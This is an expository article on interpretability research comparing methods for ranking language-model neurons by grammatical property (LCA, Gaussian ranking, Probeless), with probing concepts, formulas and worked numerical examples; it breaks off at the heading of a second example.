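# Disagreement among methods for ranking which neurons encode a linguistic property

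## What it means to rank neurons for a linguistic property

A language model turns each word it processes into a long list of numbers. This list contains information about grammar, such as whether a verb is past or present. Ranking neurons means ordering the individual numbers by how much information each one carries about a single grammatical property. Researchers have several ranking methods, and their results differ. Most experiments comparing these methods date from 2018 to 2023 and used models that are small by 2026 standards, especially BERT, which Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words.

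### From a word to a vector

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then updates the vectors. In a transformer, the design behind BERT and most later models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector for "made" depends on the words around it. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running total called the residual stream (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*). Each token therefore has a new vector after every layer, with 768 coordinates in the base version of BERT.

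The vector represents a word as used in a particular sentence. "Make" is singular in "I make" and plural in "they make", and the two occurrences get different vectors. When the model splits a word into pieces, researchers need one vector for the whole word. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, average the pieces' vectors, while Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, use the last piece's vector.

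In this literature, a neuron is one coordinate of such a vector. Durrani and colleagues apply the word even to coordinates of a whole transformer block's output, and the studies that compare rankings do the same. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses "neuron" more narrowly, for coordinates that the architecture makes special, such as the values inside a feed-forward network just after its activation function. That function acts on each coordinate separately, so the choice of axes affects the computation. The residual stream has no such step, so in principle one could rotate all its axes, adjust the weights to compensate, and have a model that behaves identically with entirely different coordinates. If the axes were that arbitrary, ranking them would tell us little.

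Evidence suggests that the coordinate axes of a layer's output are only partly arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each linguistic feature to the single best-correlated coordinate in each of 12 language models, then rotated the axes at random and repeated the matching. The match got worse after rotation for all five groups of features, which included morphology and syntax. It also stayed well below the best match that any rotation could reach. When they matched coordinates between different models, rotation lowered the average correlation only from 0.27 to 0.25, though it fell in every pair. The 12 models did not include BERT. On this evidence, a coordinate is somewhat more meaningful than a random direction, which is enough to make ranking worthwhile but not enough to expect one neuron per property.

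### Attributes, values and labelled text

An attribute is a grammatical property, such as tense, and its values are the forms it can take, such as present and past. "Makes" and "made" share a lemma, the dictionary word "make", but "makes" has the tense value present and "made" has the value past. A word can have several attributes. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) gives the example of "has", which is third person, singular and present.

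The values come from text that people have labelled, by hand or with software. Universal Dependencies is an open project that provides treebanks in over 150 languages. A treebank is a collection of sentences in which every word is labelled with its lemma, part of speech, morphological features and syntactic relations. A related project, UniMorph, lists the inflected forms of each lemma in tables, with a standard set of labels. *Marrying Universal Dependencies and Universal Morphology* (McCarthy, Silfverberg and colleagues, 2018) gives rules for converting the treebank labels into UniMorph's. Antverg and Belinkov used this conversion for nine languages and 13 attributes. With three layers per model, they had 156 configurations, each a combination of language, attribute and layer.

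The labels contain mistakes. McCarthy and colleagues found the Spanish verb "vas" ("you go") marked as feminine and plural, because it ends the way many feminine plural nouns do. Such errors carry over into any ranking computed from the labels.

### Probes and rankings

A probe is a classifier that predicts an attribute from a model's vectors. The researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, stores the vectors from one layer, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. The language model stays fixed. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, computes a score for each value of the attribute by multiplying each coordinate by a learned weight and adding the results.

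A probe that uses all 768 neurons can show that the vector encodes tense, but it does not by itself show which neurons encode it. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that a small part of the vector holds much of the information. Two neurons of multilingual BERT largely separate English past from present. Across 36 languages, about 35 of the 768 neurons were enough on average to recover a reasonable amount of the information about an attribute, and adding more brought diminishing returns.

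A ranking orders all the neurons for one attribute, from supposedly most important to least. Formally, it is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 768, and its top k are the first k entries. In an ideal ranking, the top k would be the most informative set of k neurons for every k.

Such a ranking may not exist, because neurons can be informative together without being informative alone. Suppose neuron 5 predicts tense correctly 80% of the time. Neuron 12 contains a clean tense signal plus a large fluctuation unrelated to tense, and neuron 40 contains only that fluctuation. Alone, neuron 12 predicts tense poorly and neuron 40 doesn't predict it at all. Subtracting neuron 40 from neuron 12 cancels the fluctuation and leaves a signal that predicts tense perfectly. The best single neuron is 5 but the best pair is 12 and 40, so no ranking can put the best neuron first and the best pair in the top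 two places.

### Why nobody searches for the best subset

The direct approach would be to try every subset of neurons and keep the best one of each size. This is feasible for pairs, since 768 neurons form 294,528 pairs. But there are roughly 10^79 sets of 50 neurons, and 2^768 (roughly 10^231) subsets of all sizes.

A cleverer algorithm might avoid checking them all, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The neuron studies cite *Computing optimal subsets* (Binshtok, Brafman and colleagues, 2007) for this, although its proof is about choosing a preferred set of items, not neural networks. *Variable Selection is Hard* (Foster, Karloff and Thaler, 2014) gives a closer result from statistics, on picking a few variables for a linear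 regression. It proves, under a standard assumption about complexity, that no efficient algorithm succeeds in general, even one that may pick more variables than necessary and fit the data only approximately.

These statements concern the worst case, and real problems can be easier to solve. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, solved regression problems with hundreds of candidate variables in minutes and proved that the solutions were optimal. Gurnee and colleagues applied related techniques to linear probes on language models. They could do so only for small k, and they first filtered out the neurons whose average activation differed least between the classes. Even a subset proven optimal for a linear probe may not be the best one for another kind of probe.

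The usual shortcut is greedy search, which starts with the best single neuron and repeatedly adds the neuron that helps most alongside those already chosen. With an ordinary probe, even this takes a lot of computation, because each candidate set needs a newly trained probe. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues estimate that choosing 50 BERT neurons this way would require training around 38,400 probes for a single attribute. The three main ranking methods are approximations that avoid training so many probes. One uses the weights of a single linear probe, one uses a Gaussian probe that needs training only once, and one uses differences between averages.

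### Probes that memorise, and how to catch them

A probe can be highly accurate without having found grammar in the vectors. The vector for "made" contains traces of the word's identity as well as its tense, and a flexible probe can use those traces to build a lookup table: "made" is past, "makes" is present, "walked" is past. It will score well on every later occurrence of these words, whether or not the model represents tense. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt's explainer on the Stanford NLP website, compares the model to a camera. Training a network to classify a camera's pictures would not lead anyone to conclude that the camera had learned to classify images.

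Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. It depends on the difference between a word type, such as the word "made" in general, and a word token, one occurrence of it in a text. In a control task, each word type gets a random label, and all its tokens keep that label. For tense, one could toss a coin for each word. Perhaps "made" comes out as present, "makes" as present too and "walked" as past. No language model can have learned these labels from text, so a probe that predicts them better than chance must have memorised which word goes with which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

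selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes for part of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network did about as well on the real task, at 97.3%, but it also reached 92.8% on the control task by memorising the labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

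Selectivity also depends on how many neurons the probe uses. Durrani and colleagues trained a linear probe for part of speech on all 9,984 neurons across BERT's layers and measured a selectivity of 14.45 points. With only the 400 top-ranked neurons, selectivity rose to 31.68 points, while accuracy barely changed. A probe with fewer inputs has less capacity to memorize a label for each word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity on the grounds that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. Selectivity can also conflict with other checks. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from prompts scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared,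 but a separate test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Another safeguard against memorisation, used in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), is to test the probe only on word types absent from the training data, where memorised labels are no help. Low selectivity is best taken as a warning that a probe could have memorised its answers, not as proof that it did.

### Encoded and used information

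Information about a linguistic property is encoded in a set of neurons if a probe can predict the property from them, and it is used if changing those neurons changes the model's output. Information can be encoded without being used. For example, a layer may hold a clear trace of tense that has no effect on later layers. To support a ranking of tense neurons, an intervention should change the tense of the output without changing the lemma. Antverg and Belinkov therefore count an intervention as successful if it turns the prediction "makes" into "made", but not if the prediction becomes "prepared". Because a probe's accuracy is evidence only of encoding, testing for use requires an intervention such as ablation, in which the researcher sets chosen neurons to zero or another uninformative value. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), ablating key neurons in Llama-3 changed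 the part-of-speech tag for 46.3% of verbs, compared with 4.5% for randomly chosen neurons.

### What rankings are for, and why it is hard to check them

Many researchers want rankings to help explain a model, for example by showing which parts handle tense and whether that information is concentrated or spread out. Others want to edit models. If a few neurons encode gender, changing them might reduce a bias without retraining. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) ranks learned features by their association with a language and their causal effect, to steer a model towards Hindi or Spanish. A ranking could also guide compression by showing which neurons a task doesn't need. Durrani and colleagues caution that this is difficult because removing an unimportant neuron from a low layer also disturbs the important ones above it.

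These purposes do not all need the same kind of ranking. Someone who wants a compact detector needs only neurons that predict well together. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) selects neurons to detect factual errors in a model's answers. It treats them as an efficient set of inputs, since a few hundred random neurons can recover much of the same signal. Someone editing a model needs neurons that the model uses, and someone compressing it needs to know which neurons are safe to remove.

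The methods select different neurons for the same attribute in the same layer, and there is no correct ranking to check them against. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) explain why nobody has made one in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*. A neuron often responds to several concepts, and labelling neurons by hand for many models and concepts is infeasible. Different sets of neurons can also carry the same concept, so there may be no single correct answer. If two neurons encode tense identically, one method may list the first and another the second, and both lists will predict tense equally well. Researchers therefore have to judge rankings indirectly, by their agreement with one another, by the accuracy of a probe given only the top neurons, or by how changing those neurons affects the model's output.

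## How the three methods produce a ranking

All three methods start from the same word vectors, which come from a language model and are each labeled with a value of the attribute, such as past or present. In the formulas below, h is the vector of one word, h(n) is the activation of neuron n in h, d is the number of neurons (768 for one layer of BERT-base), and z is a value of the attribute.

### Linguistic correlation analysis

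LCA trains a linear probe and ranks neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* to study translation and language models built from LSTMs, which transformers have since largely replaced. They chose a linear probe because it gives each neuron its own weights, which researchers can inspect directly.

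The probe has one weight θ(n, z) for each neuron n and each value z, so the score of a value for a given word is

s(z) = Σ θ(n, z) h(n), summed over all neurons n

It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(z | h) = exp(s(z)) / Σ exp(s(z′)), with the sum running over all values z′

This is logistic regression. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

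loss = −Σ log P(zᵢ | hᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

The first term is computed over the training words i and is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct values. ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, and ‖θ‖₂² is the sum of their squares. The researcher chooses λ₁ and λ₂, which control how much large weights add to the loss. A penalty with only the L1 term (the λ₁ term) is called lasso, and one with only the L2 term is called ridge. Using both gives the elastic net, which Zou and Hastie proposed for linear regression in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (2005).

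Zou and Hastie worked out exactly what the two terms do when the predictors are uncorrelated and have a common scale. The L1 term moves every weight towards zero by λ₁/2, stopping at zero. The L2 term then divides every weight by 1 + λ₂. If both λs are 1, weights of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0. The L1 term therefore leaves a short list of neurons with non-zero weights, while the L2 term alone shrinks all the weights without removing any neurons.

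When neurons are correlated, the L1 and L2 terms affect their weights differently. Suppose neurons 7 and 8 always have the same activation, and the probe needs a combined weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is 1 whether the weights are 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.2 and 0.8. An L1-only loss is therefore the same for each of these splits, and neuron 7 could rank near the top or at the bottom. The L2 penalty is 1 for weights of 1 and 0, but only 0.5 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so adding an L2 term makes the two weights equal. Dalvi and colleagues wanted both effects because they expected some properties to depend on a few specialised neurons and others on groups of similar ones.

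Real neurons are rarely identical. For two predictors with correlation ρ whose weights have the same sign, Zou and Hastie proved that the gap between the weights, relative to the total size of the quantity being predicted, is at most

√(2(1 − ρ)) / λ₂

At a correlation of 0.99, this limit is 0.14 if λ₂ is 1 but more than 14,000 if λ₂ is 0.00001, the value that Dalvi and colleagues used. The theorem covers linear regression with standardised predictors, so these figures do not apply exactly to LCA, but the guarantee still weakens as λ₂ shrinks. An elastic net with a tiny λ₂ may therefore do little to even out the weights of neurons that are similar but not identical.

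### Choosing the penalty

Dalvi and colleagues chose the λs by training probes for English part of speech with 81 combinations of values. Accuracy was 94.01% with no penalty and 93.40% with both λs at 0.00001, but fell below 48% when λ₁ reached 0.01. They used 0.00001 for both in all their experiments.

Durrani and colleagues found this manual choice cumbersome and automated it. For each pair of λs, they train a probe, rank the neurons and set all the activations outside the top 20% to zero. They measure the probe's accuracy, then repeat the measurement with only the bottom 20%. Each pair gets the score

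S(λ₁, λ₂) = 0.5 × (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 × (A_free − A_penalised)

A_top and A_bottom are the accuracies with only the top neurons and only the bottom neurons. A_free and A_penalised are the accuracies with all the neurons, first without any penalty and then with the λs under test. If the top neurons give 90%, the bottom neurons give 20% and the penalty lowers accuracy by 1 point, the score is 35 − 0.5 = 34.5. The search picks the λs with the highest score, and the score rises with the gap between the probe's accuracy on its own top and bottom neurons. A wide gap is therefore partly a product of the search, which makes it weaker evidence that the ranking is good.

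The values of λ are hard to compare between studies. NeuroX is a toolkit that includes Dalvi and colleagues' code, and *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (2023) presents it as a common framework for testing and comparing interpretation methods. The loss for the toolkit's linear probe differs from the published one in two ways. It averages the prediction error over each batch of words instead of adding it up over the whole training set, and its L2 term is the square root of the sum of squares. According to a note in the code, the square root makes no difference because λ₂ can compensate. That is true if the researcher retunes λ₂, but the same value no longer gives the same penalty. Both λs are 0 by default, so anyone who trains the probe without setting them gets a linear probe with no elastic net.

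### From weights to a ranking

For a single value, such as past, LCA simply sorts the neurons by the absolute size of their weights for that value. To rank neurons for the whole attribute, it has to merge the lists for the different values. Dalvi and colleagues do this by weight mass, which is the sum of the absolute weights for one value:

1. Choose a small share p, such as 1%.
2. For each value, take the neurons with the largest absolute weights until together they hold a share p of that value's weight mass.
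3. Pool the neurons from all the values, and add any new ones to the end of the ranking.
4. Increase p and repeat until it reaches 100%.

In an example from the NeuroX documentation, the pool contains neurons 2, 52 and 134 at 1%, and neurons 4, 123, 130 and 567 join it at 2%. The ranking then starts with 2, 52 and 134, followed by the other four. The order within each step is arbitrary, so neuron 134 could be the most important and still come third, though smaller steps give a finer order.

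Antverg and Belinkov replaced this merging procedure. They observed that it gave each value an equal number of places in the ranking, regardless of how many neurons were important for that value. In their example, 10 neurons are important for value A and only 2 for value B. The first 10 places go to 5 neurons for A and 5 for B, so 3 unimportant neurons rank above 5 important ones. They instead score each neuron by its mean absolute weight,

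score(n) = (1/m) Σ |θ(n, z)|, summed over the m values z

and sort by this score. They found in early experiments that it worked better and was more suitable for attributes with many values.

Antverg and Belinkov's example simplifies the published algorithm, which counts weight rather than neurons. If all of B's weight were on its 2 important neurons, B would never contribute an unimportant one. The problem arises when many small weights add up. Suppose A's 10 important neurons each hold 6% of A's weight mass. B's 2 important neurons each hold 10% of B's, and the other 766 neurons share B's remaining 80% evenly. By the time p reaches 30%, A has contributed only 5 of its 10 important neurons, while B has contributed its 2 important neurons and 96 others with tiny weights. The merging procedure does much worse here than in their example. If A and B have equal weight mass and A's other weights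 are also tiny, the mean absolute weight ranks all 12 important neurons first.

Taking the mean has a drawback too, because it can rank specialised neurons too low. Suppose an attribute has six values. A neuron with a weight of 3 for one value and 0 for the other five scores 0.5. A neuron with weights of 0.6 or −0.6 for all six scores 0.6 and ranks higher, although the first neuron may be the best available indicator of that one value.

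For attributes with two values, such as English tense, the choice between the procedures hardly matters. Only the difference between a neuron's two weights affects the probe's probabilities, and the elastic-net penalty is smallest when the weights are equal and opposite, such as 0.7 and −0.7. In a fully trained probe, the sorted list of neurons is therefore the same for both values, and both procedures return that list, except that the order within each step is arbitrary.

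### Gaussian ranking

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected that weights were an unreliable way to rank neurons, because they depend on the penalty, on how much each neuron varies and on the correlations between neurons. They proposed judging a set of neurons by its performance on held-out data (labelled words the probe has not seen in training). To make this practical, they built a probe that needs training only once.

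The probe models the vectors for each value with a multivariate Gaussian, the extension of the bell curve to many dimensions. The Gaussian for value z has a mean vector μ(z), which contains each neuron's average activation for words with that value, and a covariance matrix C(z), a 768-by-768 table. The diagonal of the table contains each neuron's variance, and the other entries measure how each pair of neurons varies together. For BERT, the mean and covariances contain 296,064 separate numbers per value. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues chose the Gaussian because, for a given mean and covariance, it makes the fewest further assumptions about the data.

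To predict the value for a new word, the probe applies Bayes' rule:

p(z | h) = p(h | z) p(z) / Σ p(h | z′) p(z′)

Here p(h | z) is the height of the Gaussian for value z at the point h, and p(z) is how common the value is. Suppose a single neuron's activation averages 0 for present-tense words and 2 for past-tense words, with a variance of 1 for both, and the two tenses are equally common. For a word with an activation of 1.5, the Gaussian for past is about 2.7 times as high as the one for present, so the probe gives past a probability of 73%. Statisticians call this classifier quadratic discriminant analysis. Unlike a linear probe, it can have a curved boundary between two values.

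#### Reading off the probe for a subset

The advantage of a Gaussian is that dropping some of its dimensions leaves another Gaussian, with the remaining numbers unchanged. Suppose there are three neurons, with mean vector (2, 0, 5) and a covariance matrix with these rows:

(4, 1, 0)
(1, 9, 2)
(0, 2, 1)

Deleting the second entry of the mean vector and the second row and column of the covariance matrix gives the Gaussian for neurons 1 and 3 alone. Its mean vector is (2, 5), and its covariance matrix has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). This is exactly the distribution that the full Gaussian implies for the pair. Repeating the deletion for each value of the attribute therefore gives a complete probe for the two neurons without retraining.

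The weights of a linear probe do not have this property, because each weight depends on which other neurons the probe can use. In the earlier example, neuron 40 contains no tense signal, but a linear probe with access to neurons 12 and 40 gives it a weight that cancels the fluctuation in neuron 12. Without neuron 12, the same weight only adds noise. In the Gaussian probe, neuron 40 has the same average and variance for past and present, so the probe for neuron 40 alone correctly treats it as uninformative.

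#### The prior

The obvious estimates of μ(z) and C(z) are the average and covariance of the training words with value z. These estimates fail when a value has too few words. For example, the Irish data of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had only 177 plural training words. Vectors for 177 words cannot vary in all 768 dimensions, so the estimated variance is exactly zero in some directions. The estimated covariance matrix therefore has no inverse, but the formula for a Gaussian requires one.

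To avoid this, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues combine the data with a prior, which is an assumption about plausible means and covariances. They use a standard choice, the Gaussian–inverse-Wishart prior, and take the most probable mean and covariance given the prior and the data. The general formulas are

μ(z) = (k₀μ₀ + N h̄) / (k₀ + N)

C(z) = (Λ₀ + S + B) / (ν₀ + N + d + 2)

N is the number of training words with value z, and h̄ is their average vector. S is the scatter matrix, which is N times the sample covariance. The prior has four parameters: μ₀, a guess at the mean; Λ₀, a matrix that stabilises the covariance; and k₀ and ν₀, which set how much influence the prior has. B is a correction that grows with the distance between h̄ and μ₀. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues set μ₀ to the sample average, Λ₀ to the sample covariance with its off-diagonal entries replaced by zeros, k₀ to 0.01,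 and ν₀ to d + 2.

If the sample average and covariance come from the words of each value separately, B is zero and μ(z) is simply the average of those words. The covariance becomes

C(z) = (Λ₀ + S) / (N + 2d + 4)

Adding Λ₀ gives every direction some variance, so the matrix has an inverse. Λ₀ counts for only about as much as one extra training word, but the denominator has a larger effect. For BERT it is N + 1,540, which shrinks the variances to about 84% of those in the data for the 8,129 English present-tense words, and to about 10% for the 177 Irish plurals. The Gaussian for a rare value is then much narrower than the real spread of its words, which can make the probe's probabilities too extreme. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues leave out values with fewer than 100 word types in any part of the data.

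#### Greedy selection

With the probe in place, the ranking comes from a greedy search. At each step, the algorithm adds the neuron that, together with those already chosen, gives the highest log-likelihood on the held-out words:

Σ log p(zᵢ | hᵢ), using only the neurons in the set under test

Log-likelihood depends on the probe's confidence, so one confident error can lower it sharply. If the probe gives the correct value a probability of 0.1%, that word lowers the total by 6.9, about as much as ten words whose correct values each get 50%. A neuron with a few extreme activations can therefore raise accuracy while lowering the log-likelihood. For this reason, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues keep selecting neurons until they have 50, even if the log-likelihood has started to fall. They note that accuracy or another measure could replace log-likelihood, which would rank the neurons differently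 using the same Gaussians.

To choose 50 neurons, the algorithm tests 768 single neurons, then 767 pairs, and so on, for a total of 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 sets. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues approximate this as 768 × 50 = 38,400. For each set, the Gaussian probe only needs a new selection of rows and columns and a pass over the held-out words. The team's experiments on 36 languages and two kinds of word vectors took less than three days on a single graphics processor.

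Greedy selection with a linear probe requires a training run for each set of neurons it tests, and a complete ranking of 768 neurons tests 295,296 sets. That is far too many runs for most purposes, but vastly fewer than the d! that Antverg and Belinkov gave, which is the number of possible rankings of d neurons.

Greedy selection never removes a neuron once it has chosen it. In the example with neurons 5, 12 and 40, it starts with neuron 5, the best single neuron, and so never tests 12 and 40 as a pair. Each neuron's rank also depends on what it adds to the neurons ranked above it. If neuron 9 is nearly a copy of neuron 5, it may rank very low even though it predicts tense almost as well on its own.

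### Probeless

Antverg and Belinkov designed Probeless so that the weaknesses of a probe could not affect the ranking. The method only requires q(z), the average vector of all words with value z. The scores are

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. The subtraction and the absolute value apply to each neuron separately, so r contains one score per neuron, and sorting the scores from highest to lowest gives the ranking. If neuron 5 averages 0.2 for present and 1.1 for past, the difference is 0.9. The formula counts each pair in both directions, which doubles every score but does not affect the order.

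Probeless still needs labelled words. It uses only average activations, so the spread around those averages doesn't affect the score. It also scores each neuron separately, so two identical neurons get the same score and appear next to each other in the ranking.

When an attribute has three values, the middle average doesn't affect the neuron's score. If a neuron's averages for the three grammatical persons are a, b and c in increasing order, the three differences are b − a, c − b and c − a, which add up to 2(c − a). A neuron with averages of 0, 0 and 1 therefore gets the same score as one with averages of 0, 0.5 and 1, even though the first neuron's averages only separate the third person from the other two and the second's separate all three. With four or more values, the middle averages affect the score, but less than the extremes.

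Every value has the same influence on the score, however rare it is. In Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' data, Finnish has ten cases, from the nominative with 25,818 training words to the translative (roughly, "becoming something") with 1,206. Each case appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so the translative average counts as much as the nominative average, even though it comes from fewer words and is probably less precise.

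#### The one-against-rest version

Fan and colleagues give a different formula for Probeless. They rank neurons for one concept at a time, such as nouns, with the score

R(n, C) = μ(C) − μ(Ĉ)

where μ(C) is the average activation of neuron n over words that belong to the concept, and μ(Ĉ) is its average over all other words. This changes the method in two ways.

One change is that the score has a sign. Suppose neuron 5 averages 2 for nouns and 1 for other words, while neuron 9 averages −3 for nouns and 2 for other words. Neuron 9 has the larger absolute difference, so it ranks first by that measure. But its signed score is −5, compared with 1 for neuron 5, so it falls towards the bottom. The signed formula gives high ranks to neurons with higher activations for nouns and misses those with lower activations, although a negative activation can be just as informative.

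The other change is that all the remaining words form a single group, so differences within that group can cancel out. Suppose the other words are half verbs and half adjectives, and a neuron averages 0 for nouns, 1 for verbs and −1 for adjectives. The other words then average 0, so the neuron's score for nouns is 0. Comparing nouns with verbs and adjectives separately would give a difference of 1 in each case. The score also depends on word frequencies, because common tags dominate the average of the other words.

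The NeuroX code for ranking neurons by a single tag differs from the printed formula on both points. It adds up the absolute differences between the tag's average and the average of each other tag. Fan and colleagues state that the methods they studied are available in the toolkit, so their experiments may have used this code, in which case the printed formula is only a loose description. Anyone reproducing their rankings would need to check which one they used, because the formula and the code can order the same neurons very differently.

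In an appendix, Fan and colleagues also propose a variant called MeanSelect, which divides the signed difference by the neuron's range (its highest activation minus its lowest among the concept's words). This stops a neuron from ranking high just because all its activations are large. But the range depends on only two words, so a single extreme activation can move a neuron far down the list.

### One name, several procedures

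Studies sometimes use the same name for different procedures. Durrani and colleagues apply LCA with the weight-mass procedure to all 9,984 neurons of BERT at once. Antverg and Belinkov rank the 768 neurons of one layer at a time by mean absolute weight. Fan and colleagues train a separate LCA probe for each part-of-speech tag, using equal numbers of words with the tag and randomly chosen words without it, and sort the neurons by absolute weight, so they have no lists to merge. They set both λs to 0.01, a combination that gave an accuracy of only 46% in Dalvi and colleagues' original search, though on a different task and with different models. They also count the lasso-only and ridge-only versions as separate methods.

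The one-against-rest design affects Gaussian ranking too. In the original version, each value of the property has its own Gaussian. When the task is to tell nouns from everything else, one Gaussian has to cover verbs, adjectives, punctuation and all other tags. This mixed group is less likely to follow a bell curve than words that share a tag. A poor result for Gaussian ranking in this design may therefore not apply to the original version.

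The table compares the methods in their main forms.

| | LCA | Gaussian ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | Important neurons have large weights in a linear probe | The vectors for each value follow a Gaussian | Important neurons have different averages for different values |
| What it optimises | Prediction error on the training words plus the elastic-net penalty | Log-likelihood on held-out words, one neuron at a time | Nothing; it computes the scores directly |
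| Role of the other neurons | All the weights are fitted together | Each choice depends on the neurons already chosen | None |
| Cost | One training run per attribute, plus one for each combination of λs tried | One fit per attribute, then tests of 37,175 sets for the top 50 neurons | One average per value and a sort |
| Choices that change the ranking | λ₁ and λ₂; weight mass or mean absolute weight; all values together or one against the rest | The prior; log-likelihood or another measure; all values together or one against the rest | Signed or absolute differences; pairs of values or one against the rest; whether to divide by the range |

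## Why the three scores can disagree: the mathematics and worked examples

The three methods can rank the same neurons differently even with unlimited data and perfect labels, because their scores depend in different ways on a neuron's scale and on its correlations with other neurons. The simplest case that shows this is an attribute with two equally common values, such as present and past tense, where the word vectors for each value follow a Gaussian and the two Gaussians have different means but the same covariance matrix.

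### Three formulas from one set of assumptions

Let Δμ be the average vector for past minus the average vector for present, and let Σ be the shared covariance matrix. Probeless uses only Δμ. Its score for neuron n is |Δμ(n)|, ignoring the factor of 2 that comes from counting each pair of values twice.

For the linear probe, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that a word is past. The formula for a Gaussian contains terms that are quadratic in h, but two Gaussians with the same covariance have the same quadratic terms, which cancel. What remains is a weighted sum of the activations:

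log [P(past | h) / P(present | h)] = wᵀh + constant, with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Statisticians call this linear discriminant analysis. Logistic regression has the same form, so an LCA probe trained with no penalty and plenty of data learns the same w, where w(n) is the difference between neuron n's weight for past and its weight for present. LCA then ranks the neurons by |w(n)|.

For Gaussian ranking, what matters is how far apart the two averages are relative to the spread of the vectors. For a set S of neurons, this squared distance is

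D²(S) = Δμ_Sᵀ Σ_S⁻¹ Δμ_S

where the subscript means keeping only the entries for the neurons in S. The log-odds of past words have a mean of D²/2 and a variance of D², and those of present words have a mean of −D²/2 and the same variance. D² therefore determines how well the probe performs. Its expected log-likelihood on new words rises with D², and its accuracy is the share of a bell curve that lies below D/2 standard deviations above the mean. At each step, greedy selection adds the neuron that increases D² the most.

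A little algebra puts the three scores in a common form. Suppose a linear regression predicts neuron n from some other neurons, among words with the same tense. Let v(n) be the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. Let e(n) be the neuron's mean difference minus the difference that the regression would predict from the other neurons' mean differences. Then:

- Probeless scores neuron n by |Δμ(n)|, with no regression.
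- The linear weight is |e(n)| / v(n), where the regression uses all the other neurons.
- The Gaussian gain is e(n)² / v(n), where the regression uses only the neurons already chosen.

If the neurons are uncorrelated, e(n) is the mean difference and v(n) is the neuron's variance. The methods can still disagree, because only two of them divide by the variance, and only one of those two squares the difference first.

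### Example 1: neurons on different scales

Take three independent neurons with the following mean differences and standard deviations.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (Probeless) | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Standard deviation | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | |
| Linear weight | 0.25 | 8 | 6 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Gain in D² (Gaussian ranking) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 3, 2, 1 |
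| Best accuracy from this neuron alone | 69% | 84% | 93% | |

Each method puts a different neuron first. Neuron 1 has the largest mean difference, but that difference is no larger than the neuron's standard deviation, so its activations for the two tenses overlap heavily. Neuron 2 has the largest weight mainly because its activations are small and the probe has to multiply them by a large number. Neuron 3 separates the tenses best.

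The scores disagree here because they depend differently on the unit of measurement. Multiplying a neuron's activations by ten multiplies its Probeless score by ten, divides its linear weight by ten, and leaves its gain in D² unchanged. Standardising the activations removes this difference. After each neuron's activations are divided by their within-tense standard deviation, the mean differences and the linear weights are both 1, 2 and 3, and the gains are still 1, 4 and 9, so all three methods rank the neurons in the order 3, 2, 1. Researchers usually divide by the overall standard deviation instead, which includes the gap between the tenses, but this changes only the numbers here and not the order.

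To find neurons that distinguish original from AI-written prose, *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) ranks them by Cohen's d, which standardises the mean difference by dividing it by the pooled standard deviation. For independent neurons, this gives the same order as Gaussian ranking under the assumptions above.

A penalty also changes the order, because large weights cost more and a neuron with small activations needs a large weight. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the weights of the discriminant under a ridge penalty:

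w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

The matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the penalty adds λ to every neuron's variance. With λ at 1, the weights in Example 1 become 0.24, 0.47 and 1.20, which rank the neurons in the same order as the Gaussian method. With λ at 20, they become 0.111, 0.025 and 0.074, which give the Probeless order. Changing λ alone can therefore make the linear method reproduce either of the other two rankings on the same data.

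This is a general pattern. When λ is much larger than all the variances, the weights are close to Δμ/λ, so a heavily penalised linear probe ranks neurons almost exactly as Probeless does. A logistic probe behaves the same way under a strong L2 penalty if the two values are equally common. Under an L1 penalty that is just short of removing every neuron, the one that survives is the neuron with the largest mean difference. (These values of λ apply to the discriminant and are not comparable with the λs of LCA.)

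### Example 2: two neurons with nearly the same information

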